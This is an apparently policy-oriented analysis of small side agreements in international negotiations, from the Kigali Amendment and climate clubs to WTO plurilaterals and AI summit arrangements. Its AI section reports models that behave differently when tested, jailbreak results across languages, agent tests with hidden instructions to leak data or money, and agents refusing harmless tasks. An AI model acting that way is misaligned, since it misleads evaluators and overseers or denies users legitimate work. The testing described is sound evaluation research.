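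These figures covered the conversion of factories but left out training and project preparation. Saudi Arabia and several other countries asked for a full count of the costs, while the EU thought different assumptions would have made its own proposal look better. Even so, the panel had weakened the argument that delay would save money, and it had given all the delegations a common set of estimates to debate.

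### What only ministers could settle

The panel could show that starting early was cheaper, but not which countries should do so. When the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, developing countries proposed two possible sets of baseline years for measuring future cuts. Canada complained that it was hard to negotiate without knowing which set each country would choose. By Thursday night the contact group had adjourned without discussing some of the critical issues, and many delegates had lost hope.

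More than 40 ministers had come to Kigali, so negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Ministers and senior officials met bilaterally on Friday morning, and an informal group put together the final package that evening. Lawyers drafted the treaty text as the decisions came in. The parties adopted it at 6:54 on Saturday morning.

Each region gave something up. Southeast Asian countries wanted developing countries to freeze their HFC use in 2025 but accepted 2024. African, island and some Latin American countries wanted faster action than they got. Russia and four of its neighbours got a larger allowance and a slower start. Russia also proposed at the last minute that payments to the fund for HFC work be voluntary. The EU answered that many countries had agreed to the amendment only because of the money, and Russia dropped the demand in return for a statement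 on the record.

The Kigali Amendment has four timetables, set out here as cuts from each country's baseline, following the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2018):

| | Most developed countries | Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states |
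|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC years in baseline | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Added share of HCFC baseline | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze | None | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 5% in 2020 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second cut | 40% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 70% in 2029 | 70% in 2029 | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
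| Fourth cut | 80% in 2034 | 80% in 2034 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 85% in 2036 | – | – |

The baseline *B* is the average HFC level *H* in the reference years plus a share *s* of the country's older baseline for HCFCs, *C*:

*B* = *H* + *sC*

The second term allows for equipment that was still moving from HCFCs to HFCs. Suppose a developing country in the earlier group used HFCs equivalent to 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020–2022, and had an HCFC baseline of 60 million. Its limit from 2024 is 100 + 0.65 × 60 = 139 million tonnes. Under the "freeze", its use can therefore grow by more than a third before the first cut. The limit then falls to about 125 million in 2029 and about 28 million in 2045. Governments agreed on the formula before the reference years, which gave them a reason not to cut early, because every tonne used in those years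 would raise their later limits.

The timetables put developed countries first for an economic reason. IGSD (2016), an American environmental group, expected their early action to bring HFC substitutes into mass production and lower their price before developing countries had to switch. China, the largest producer of HFCs, was in the earlier of the two developing-country groups.

The amendment took effect on 1 January 2019 and binds the countries that have ratified it. China and India did so in 2021 and the United States in 2022. It will eventually also restrict trade in HFCs with countries that stay out, which gives them a strong reason to join. Governments can tighten the schedules later, as they have often done for other chemicals under the protocol. *Kigali Amendment*, by the industry body EFCTC, notes that the parties review the technology every five years and that a clause could let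 India's group delay its freeze by two years if demand grows quickly.

The usual estimate is that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. According to the Ozone Secretariat, strong measures on energy efficiency could raise that to more than 1°C. But Rwanda's environment minister cited both numbers at the opening session, before anyone knew the final timetable, so they cannot be estimates of what the parties adopted. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel put the effect at 0.3–0.5°C, relative to a future in which HFC use keeps growing. Some of the reduction would have happened anyway, since the EU had passed its own phase-down law in 2014. Even so, the effect is far larger than any that can be shown for the coalition pledges.

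### A climate group that lapsed

The COP created the Ad Hoc Working Group on Long-term Cooperative Action in Bali in 2007 and gave it two years, because governments wanted an agreed outcome in Copenhagen in 2009. The group covered nearly all of climate policy, including a long-term goal, emissions cuts, adaptation, technology and finance. Its mandate did not say whether the outcome should be a treaty. By mid-2009 the draft had grown to about 200 pages, far more than ministers could sort out in a few days. The leaders negotiated the much shorter Copenhagen Accord themselves instead.

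Governments then kept extending the group's mandate. At Cancún in 2010, a separate contact group took up proposals for a new treaty. Third World Network reports that its chair, Michael Zammit Cutajar, ended the talks after an exchange of views because he thought more discussion would be unproductive. The small island states wanted to continue that afternoon, but he said there was no facility for another meeting and decided against informal consultations. He could send the COP president only a summary of the parties' views.

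The long-term group closed in 2012 without a treaty. The UNFCCC lists its mandate as fulfilled by decisions adopted at three COPs. That is partly fair, because one of those decisions established the Green Climate Fund, now the world's largest dedicated climate fund. But the group did not settle how far each country should cut its emissions, which was the main reason many governments had wanted the group.

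### Why one group succeeded

The most obvious difference is that the climate group faced a much larger question. The Kigali negotiators were dealing with 18 gases, and manufacturers had already replaced similar chemicals twice. The climate group had to consider how countries produce energy, grow food and use land. An expert panel can compare four timetables for refrigerants, but it could have told ministers little about how to divide up the world's emissions.

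The HFC negotiators also had a fund that had been paying for similar work since the early 1990s, whereas governments in the climate talks were arguing about the obligations and the fund at the same time. Continuity probably helped too, since members of the protocol's technology panel serve terms of up to four years and often stay longer, while the long-term climate group had a new chair every year. Even with this continuity, some developing countries in Dubai questioned both the panels' science and how the fund's committee spent its money.

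Each group reported to a body that could adopt its work. The Montreal Protocol's parties can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but the COP could act only by consensus. Nobody used the vote in Dubai or Kigali, and the option of voting did not stop one country from extracting concessions, though it may have made a complete refusal less attractive.

The HFC talks had a narrow question, experts, a fund and a voting rule from the start, but the parties still spent six years arguing about whether to negotiate. Those features therefore don't explain why the talks succeeded in 2016 and not in 2010. In 2015 the parties added a target date, extra meetings and a specific promise of money. This makes a mandate with a target date look important, but the long-term climate group had one too and missed its date, and governments in the HFC talks may have accepted a date only because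 they were already prepared to settle.

A working group can also succeed without a narrow question. The climate group's successor, which worked from 2011 to 2015, had an equally broad subject and the same consensus rule, but produced the Paris Agreement on time. Under its mandate, the result was to apply to all parties and have legal force. Governments also made the negotiation much smaller by letting each country write its own emissions target. The group could then concentrate on common rules, but nobody negotiated whether the targets were strong enough.

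## Do small deals help or weaken the wider negotiation?

A country that stays out of a pledge to cut emissions still benefits when the members carry it out. Economists call this free-riding. It limits what a voluntary coalition can achieve alone, and therefore how far small deals can replace a wider agreement. Small deals may also make the wider agreement easier or harder to reach.

### How large a voluntary coalition can stay

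No court or police force can make a state keep an environmental treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asks which treaties would last if every member were free to leave. In a simplified version of his reasoning, 100 identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country would cut alone, because the cost would exceed its own benefit. If *n* countries cut together, each of them ends up with *n* − 3.5.

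| Members acting | Each member's gain | What a member would get by leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | The coalition collapses |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three would then stop | Everyone stays |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four would carry on | One member leaves |

If one of five members leaves, the other four still gain 0.5 each by acting, so they continue and the leaver gets a benefit of 4 without acting. If one of four leaves, the other three would lose by acting, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. Four is therefore the only stable size. In general, if acting costs a country *c* and gives every country *b*, the stable coalition is the smallest whole number *n* for which *nb* > *c*.

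A coalition of four achieves little. Its members gain 0.5 each and the 96 outsiders gain 4 each, for a total of 386, compared with 9,650 if all 100 countries acted. If the cost were 90.5, the stable coalition would have 91 members and capture 91% of the possible gain, but that possible gain would be only 950. Barrett's fuller models lead to the same discouraging result, that large coalitions hold together mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

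One of those models is a repeated game, like the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but the punishment for cheating must also be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the countries imposing it would not all prefer to drop it. If 99 countries stop cutting emissions to punish one, they hurt themselves too, and they would soon prefer to forgive the offender and start again. A government that expects this has little reason to cut its own emissions.

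Actual treaties are larger than this suggests. According to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries, and more than three-quarters of agreements have over five. That doesn't refute Barrett, because many large agreements require little of their members, as several of the climate pledges do. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that a coalition can be large and grow over time if its members cooperate only partially.

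Summits usually produce several coalitions at once. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports a test with two parallel agreements, in which Barrett's result still held when there were many countries. A single coalition has to satisfy three conditions: membership pays, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Two coalitions have to satisfy eight in total, because each must meet those three and also have no members who want to switch to the other.

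### Nordhaus's climate club

The American economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to penalise countries for staying out.

In the example above, a country that leaves a club of 100 saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 from its own cuts, so it gains 2.5. Tariffs that cost it more than that would keep it in. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.05, the other 99 members would impose a loss of 4.95, which is more than enough to hold the club together. But a club of ten would impose a loss of only 0.5, which is too little to attract new members. Outsiders would have no reason to join until the club had more than 50 members.

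In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled clubs whose members adopt a carbon price and impose a tariff on non-members. The model covered 15 regions of the world, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $50, a tariff of about 5% secured more than 90% of the gains from full cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because a higher carbon price makes joining more expensive but does not raise the penalty for staying out.

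The most serious objection is that outsiders could retaliate with tariffs of their own, which would hurt members too and might lead some to leave. A flat tariff would also fall on poor countries that have emitted little, unless the club exempted them. And it would breach trade rules, which generally forbid a government to charge one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) more than another. Nordhaus proposed amending trade law to allow the tariff and ban retaliation, but WTO members make such changes by consensus, so the countries facing the penalty could block it. The G7 founded a Climate Club in 2022 but left out the tariff.

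### The argument over small groups

Other advocates of small groups rely less on penalties. In *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), the political scientist David Victor argued that the largest emitters should negotiate first and admit others later. About a dozen emitters, counting the EU as one, produce roughly three-quarters of the world's greenhouse gases, so a small group could still cover most emissions. Each member could also make its offer conditional on the others' offers, which is hardly practical among nearly 200 countries. Victor's model was the postwar trade system, which began with 23 countries in 1947 and grew into the WTO, now with 166 members.

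Robert Keohane, a scholar of international institutions, made a broader argument with Victor the same year. Their article *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* describes climate governance as a loose set of institutions with no single one in charge. They thought this could work better than one comprehensive treaty, because countries' interests differ from one problem to the next and governments can revise one arrangement without reopening all the others. But they wanted the arrangements to be compatible with one another, and accountable and fair to the people affected.

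Critics object that small groups deny excluded countries a say. A small island state has few emissions to trade away, so much of its bargaining power comes from its right to object under the consensus rule. It loses that power if the main emitters settle the terms elsewhere. Defenders reply that a universal negotiation that produces nothing doesn't protect the island either, and that a group can open its text to latecomers. But signing a finished text gives a country much less influence than helping to draft it. Excluded countries have more influence if the group has to bring its draft back to the full meeting.

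A second worry is that governments will choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements. A government could avoid a strict coalition, join a lenient one and cite its membership as proof of effort. That government would probably have weakened the text in a universal forum, though, and its absence at least lets the strict coalition keep its own terms. The lenient coalition does more damage if it draws away governments that would otherwise have joined the strict one.

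Announcements can also distract ministers from the main text. India made a similar complaint about trade in September 2026, warning in a submission that agreements among some members could "divert attention and negotiating resources" from matters of interest to poorer countries (quoted in The Indian Express, *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal*, 2026). The usual reply is that a successful small deal builds confidence for a larger one. Both effects are plausible but hard to observe. At Antalya, for example, the electrification pledge drew a lot of attention, but the dispute that prevented agreement on the main text began years before the pledge.

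### Gift baskets at the Nuclear Security Summits

Between 2010 and 2016, world leaders met four times to discuss how to keep terrorists from obtaining the materials for a nuclear weapon. Forty-seven countries attended the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington, and 53 the second, in Seoul. According to Laura Holgate, an American official who helped to run the summits, a meeting of almost 200 leaders would have been too large to make progress, so the organisers invited a varied group and hoped that other countries would accept its conclusions as legitimate (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018, *The Nuclear Security Summits*).

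Each Nuclear Security Summit adopted a communiqué by consensus. Individual countries also made their own promises, called "house gifts", and from 2012 groups of countries made joint ones, called "gift baskets". Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 13 gift baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. Of the 53 countries at the 2012 summit in Seoul, 48 joined at least one. A European official told Arms Control Today (*Summit ‘Gift Baskets’ Seen As Key*, 2014) that the baskets allowed countries to go beyond the "least common denominator" of the communiqué.

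Some of the baskets produced work as well as promises. The Netherlands had worked since 2011 on nuclear forensics, the tracing of stolen material to its source. By the 2014 summit, it had finished a shared vocabulary and an online training platform, and 24 countries endorsed the result. Britain led a basket on protecting sensitive nuclear information, asked its members to report back before the next summit and published what 21 of them had done. That basket's membership rose from 31 countries to 35.

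The most ambitious basket came from the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands in 2014. Members promised to implement the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) guidance on nuclear security, which is otherwise voluntary, to assess themselves and invite peer reviews, and to ensure that the people in charge of security were competent. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* explains that the sponsors then submitted the text to the agency, which circulated it and so opened it to all IAEA members, including the many not invited to the summits. China and India joined in 2016, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama’s last nuclear security summit*. This is close to what Victor had in mind, though countries that joined later had to accept the text as written.

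There is little sign that the baskets weakened the wider effort. Countries adopted all four communiqués, and the main treaty on protecting nuclear material became stronger. Countries had agreed in 2005 to extend it to material in storage, but too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, when the amendment took effect. Countries also used the communiqués and house gifts to promote ratification, so the baskets explain at most part of the rise. An Indonesian-led basket offered countries a kit for writing the necessary laws, but an American lawyer told Arms Control Today that it would not help many of those that had yet to ratify.

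The baskets tended not to last. Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, found most of the 11 joint statements that the IAEA had circulated "dormant". In five years, only the one on insider threats had gained any new countries. About 40 governments set up a contact group in 2016 to continue the work, but Holgate calls it "moribund". Russia's war in Ukraine and American budget cuts explain some of this. But the summits had also given governments a deadline for reporting progress to other leaders, and nothing replaced it.

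The IAEA's own meetings have since become more contentious. At its 2024 conference on nuclear security, opponents blocked agreement on the conclusions, but groups of countries still agreed on two new joint statements. As at the summits, small agreements allowed countries to get something done when consensus failed.

### Subset agreements at the World Trade Organization

WTO members have been deadlocked over agriculture for almost two decades. In 2017, groups of members that wanted new rules on other subjects began negotiating among themselves. These talks became known as joint statement initiatives because the groups announced them in joint statements. One, on the licensing of services, took effect in 2024 because its participants could write the terms into their individual lists of commitments. The agreements on investment and electronic commerce have to be added to the WTO's rulebook, which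 India and others have blocked.

Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement contains agreements that bind only the members that accept them. Adding one requires a consensus of all members, so any member can block an agreement that it would not have to join.

The investment agreement commits its participants to making their rules for foreign investors clearer and their procedures simpler. It has 131 participants, or 79% of the WTO's membership, and many of them are poor countries. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) counts twelve failed attempts to add it to the WTO rulebook. Türkiye withdrew its objection at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, leaving only India opposed, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. India's trade minister said his country had shown "the courage to stand alone",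 as quoted in Business Standard's *India opposes China-led investment pact's inclusion in WTO framework* (2026).

India objects to putting the investment facilitation pact in the WTO partly because it says investment is outside the organisation's mandate, and members did once drop the subject by consensus. The New Indian Express' *China’s investment facilitation pact at WTO may pose systemic risks, caution experts* adds the concern that participants in an Annex 4 agreement can amend it without other members' consent, and might later add, for example, a right for foreign companies to sue governments. India also wants a permanent settlement on its public grain stocks, which it regards as critical for its farmers. Nandi, in *India backs investment facilitation objectives; says WTO not right forum*, cites a Delhi think tank as saying the government fears that deals among subsets of members would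 sideline talks on farm subsidies and create a two-tier organisation.

The fear about precedent is reasonable, because nobody can be sure what a group will add once it has a place in the rulebook. The claim about farm subsidies is weaker, since the agriculture talks were stuck for years before the initiatives began. Subset deals also did not cause the main failure at Yaoundé, which IISD traces to a dispute among the whole membership over how long to extend a ban on customs duties for things like downloads and streaming. Still, governments that get what they want from smaller agreements may have less reason to make concessions on agriculture, and the record of any one meeting would not show this.

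The supporters of the e-commerce agreement still want a place in Annex 4, but they decided not to wait for it. Around 90 members had taken part in the talks, but only 66 announced at Yaoundé that they would apply the agreement among themselves through interim arrangements. Those 66 account for about 70% of world trade, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026). The WTO's director-general agreed to receive their ratifications, and they expect the WTO secretariat to support the agreement, including in disputes.

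This use of shared staff worried even some members that normally support subset deals. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long argument in July 2026 in which the United States insisted that the deal was "not a WTO agreement". Pakistan objected that nobody had consulted the other members about using the WTO's institutions, though it did not object to the deal's contents. Third World Network likewise says that an agreement outside the WTO would have been relatively uncontroversial. A coalition that uses a forum's secretariat therefore has to satisfy outsiders in a way that one with its own staff does not.

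India softened its language that September, after a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies and talks with China. It proposed principles for "guardrails" to protect members who stay out of a subset deal. According to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026), experts disagree about whether India has changed its position or only wants to appear more conciliatory. Turning the principles into rules could take a long time. In October a group of 64 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries also proposed limits on such deals, even though 40 of them are in the investment agreement. As of mid-October, neither the investment agreement nor the e-commerce agreement had been added to the rulebook.

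In the case of the ban on digital customs duties, a small deal partly replaced a larger one. WTO members had renewed the ban repeatedly since 1998, but it lapsed after the Yaoundé meeting, with Brazil opposed to a four-year extension, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. In May the United States and others promised to keep observing it among themselves and invited the remaining members to join. The head of the International Chamber of Commerce, quoted by Nation Thailand, welcomed the pact as a stopgap but said it was no substitute for a WTO-wide agreement. The governments most likely to impose the duties presumably did not join.

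### The Copenhagen Accord

People usually cite the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit as a warning against small groups. Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, gathered the leaders of 26 countries in a closed room while delegates from the other countries waited. According to *Copenhagen and After* (2013), published by the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, he planned to get a text from this group and then "ram it through" the full conference. Barack Obama settled the text's most difficult points with four other leaders in a meeting he had joined uninvited.

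The conference had only a few hours to consider the result. ASIL's *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* reports that Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua led the objections and described the process as a "coup d'état" against the United Nations. Sudan's delegate also called the text "a suicide note for Africa", according to a Harvard Kennedy School case study. After a night of talks, the conference agreed only to "take note" of the accord. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that the conference also created a procedure for countries to sign up later. The UN's climate chief told reporters that taking note was a way of recognising a text without associating oneself with it, according to Inside Climate News' *Conference of Parties ‘Takes Note Of’ Copenhagen Accord*.

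The result was humiliating for the leaders, but most countries, about 140, eventually associated themselves with the Copenhagen Accord. More than 80, including China and India, submitted targets or plans for 2020. Unlike under the Kyoto Protocol, each government wrote its own pledge, and developing countries made pledges too.

A year later at Cancún, the COP brought the national pledges into the formal negotiations and adopted the accord's 2°C limit and its promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. The Paris Agreement extended the pledge model to every country and required new pledges every five years. A similar model would probably have emerged anyway, because the United States would not accept another Kyoto and Australia had already proposed national schedules of commitments in 2009. Still, the accord showed that China and India would put pledges in writing alongside the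 United States, which was much of what the Paris negotiators later relied on.

The response at Cancún also suggests that much of the anger in Copenhagen was about procedure. Mexico, the host, consulted widely and promised that there would be no secret text. Much of the same substance then passed, with only Bolivia objecting. Mexico's methods don't explain all of the difference, because the failure to reach a universal treaty was also easier to accept a year later. The contents of the Copenhagen deal may have done more harm than the procedure. The leaders in Copenhagen let each government decide how much to promise, and the pledges for 2020 added up to far less than the 2°C limit required.

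## What side arrangements have the AI summits produced?

The AI summits' declarations have tended to gain signatories and lose content. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which dealt with the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. The leaders' declaration in Seoul the next year had 11 signatories. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 in Paris in 2025, but the United States and the UK refused to sign. The UK wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security, while the United States reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. In New Delhi in February 2026, 91 countries endorsed the declaration, according to Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the text did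 not mention frontier AI.

Governments and companies have also made several smaller arrangements at and between the summits. Some would not exist without the summits, while others have little to do with them.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments backed a plan for a group of scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to report on the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI. The whole meeting commissioned this work, so it is not strictly a side agreement and is more like the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) thought the group could lead to a permanent organisation, but at the time he headed a think tank that had argued for such a panel.

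Bengio's team published the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the contributing experts had full discretion over the content.

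According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Good results before release are therefore less reassuring than they used to be for governments that rely on testing. In 2025 several companies also released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

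A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. The editors made this point in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, and they published two interim updates in late 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between yearly editions.

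The report's influence on policy is hard to judge. Tanner and colleagues record that California's law on frontier AI draws on it for its reporting rules, and that participants in a closed discussion in July 2026 saw its risk categories in Chinese AI law. The report has had less influence on the summits themselves. The New Delhi declaration, issued less than three weeks after the second edition appeared, left out frontier AI. The ozone panel had more influence because negotiators asked it to compare specific proposals and then had to choose between them. Bengio's report makes no policy recommendations, and no AI negotiators are waiting for its conclusions.

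The UN panel may eventually make the summit's report redundant. Bengio co-chairs the 40-member panel, which presented its first report to all UN member states in July 2026. The panel declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise its evidence.

### The network of institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the UK and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. A network of institutes followed, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States (NIST, 2024).

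The members agreed to work on research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as fake images. The largest part of the first year's money, $3.8 million, was due to come through USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

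The network has published three joint tests:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore and the UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in the fraud and leaks strand |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests, such as help with crimes or breaches of privacy | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; cybersecurity |
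| Languages | 14, in the general knowledge test | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leaks strand |

The first was a trial of the process. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the three teams put the same mathematics questions to the same model. The questions were already too easy for it, but the teams wanted to see whether they would get the same result. Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy and the Americans about 96%. When the teams compared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's working and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore then corrected its figure to 96.2%.

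In the reading test, each team deliberately wrote its own prompts. The Americans spent more time on theirs and told the model to reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in their test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. If all three governments had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed in one country and failed in two. Governments that want to recognise each other's tests would have to settle details like these first.

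In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members produced over 6,000 translated prompts. Another model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. These results come from a single run in each language and few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

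The third exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each model 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a false identity. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. On average, one model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%.

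Those figures measure more than how safely the agents behaved. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A sample of 156 also has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues say their main aim was to improve the method, and the exercise is more useful for that than as a measure of risk. For example, it showed that models are unreliable judges of other models. One judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

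The members did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every institute's role in the three exercises and found that the leaders always ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya annotated answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, and Canada is much richer, so money alone does not explain the division. The documents cannot show whether either country wanted a larger role. But if Kenya's institute took part without learning to run such tests, the network has spread less expertise than its list of members suggests.

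### A new name and a narrower job

The word "safety" began to disappear from the institutes' names in 2025. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network met in San Diego and, according to the UK government, renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator.

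The United States did not take part in the third joint test, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and is still a member. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests and for rigorous measurement. The Trump administration might have found it easier to leave if the network had kept the word "safety" in its name.

The network now mostly writes guidance, and Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after the third. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points that the network's members had agreed on by early 2026, for instance that evaluators should define their objectives in advance and report their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members did not agree on how much to disclose when a test could help someone misuse a model. In July 2026 they met again in Seoul and completed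 their first guide to best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guide is for independent evaluators and covers the kinds of choices that produced three different scores in the first joint test. The members plan further guidance on agents.

The network no longer depends on the AI summits for its meetings. It met in San Diego and Seoul alongside large machine-learning conferences, which many of the people it needs already attend. It also planned to meet in New Delhi during the summit there.

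### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that they also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, explaining how they would do this. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 20 signatories, including those added up to February 2025.

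Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them, including OpenAI, Meta, Naver and G42. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that the other eight had not done so by late 2025, more than nine months after the deadline. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. If drafts do not count, slightly fewer met the deadline, because xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and did not finalise it until August.

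The Seoul commitments could have caused at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit. The timing of those nine is fairly good evidence that the deadline mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, and the Paris summit opened on the tenth. Velasco and colleagues, writing just before Paris, considered regular summits essential for turning discussions into firm commitments. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish but in no hurry. Eight companies ignored it and suffered no obvious penalty.

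Publishing a framework is also the easiest of the promises to keep. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against risk-management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low marks. They found the wording too vague to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. They acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The weakness matters more now that lawmakers have begun to build these frameworks into legal reporting requirements. Those requirements are arguably the commitments' largest effect, though lawmakers might have introduced something similar anyway.

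The companies' promises in New Delhi were milder. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers are to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. IAPS considers this a retreat from the Seoul commitments because the new ones focus much less on severe risks. Testing across languages is useful, as the network's second exercise showed, but a company could fulfil both promises without ever having to withhold a model.

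### Bilateral deals and the Paris initiatives

The American and British AI safety institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Ministers signed the memorandum of understanding in Washington, following plans the two governments had announced at Bletchley. The institutes would align their methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test.

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. NIST says the institutes ran separate but complementary tests on o1 and gave OpenAI the findings before the model was released. By contrast, the network's first two exercises used models that anyone could download. One advantage of a bilateral deal is that a company is probably more willing to show an unreleased model to two institutes than to ten. The American institute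 has since made its own testing agreements with at least five developers.

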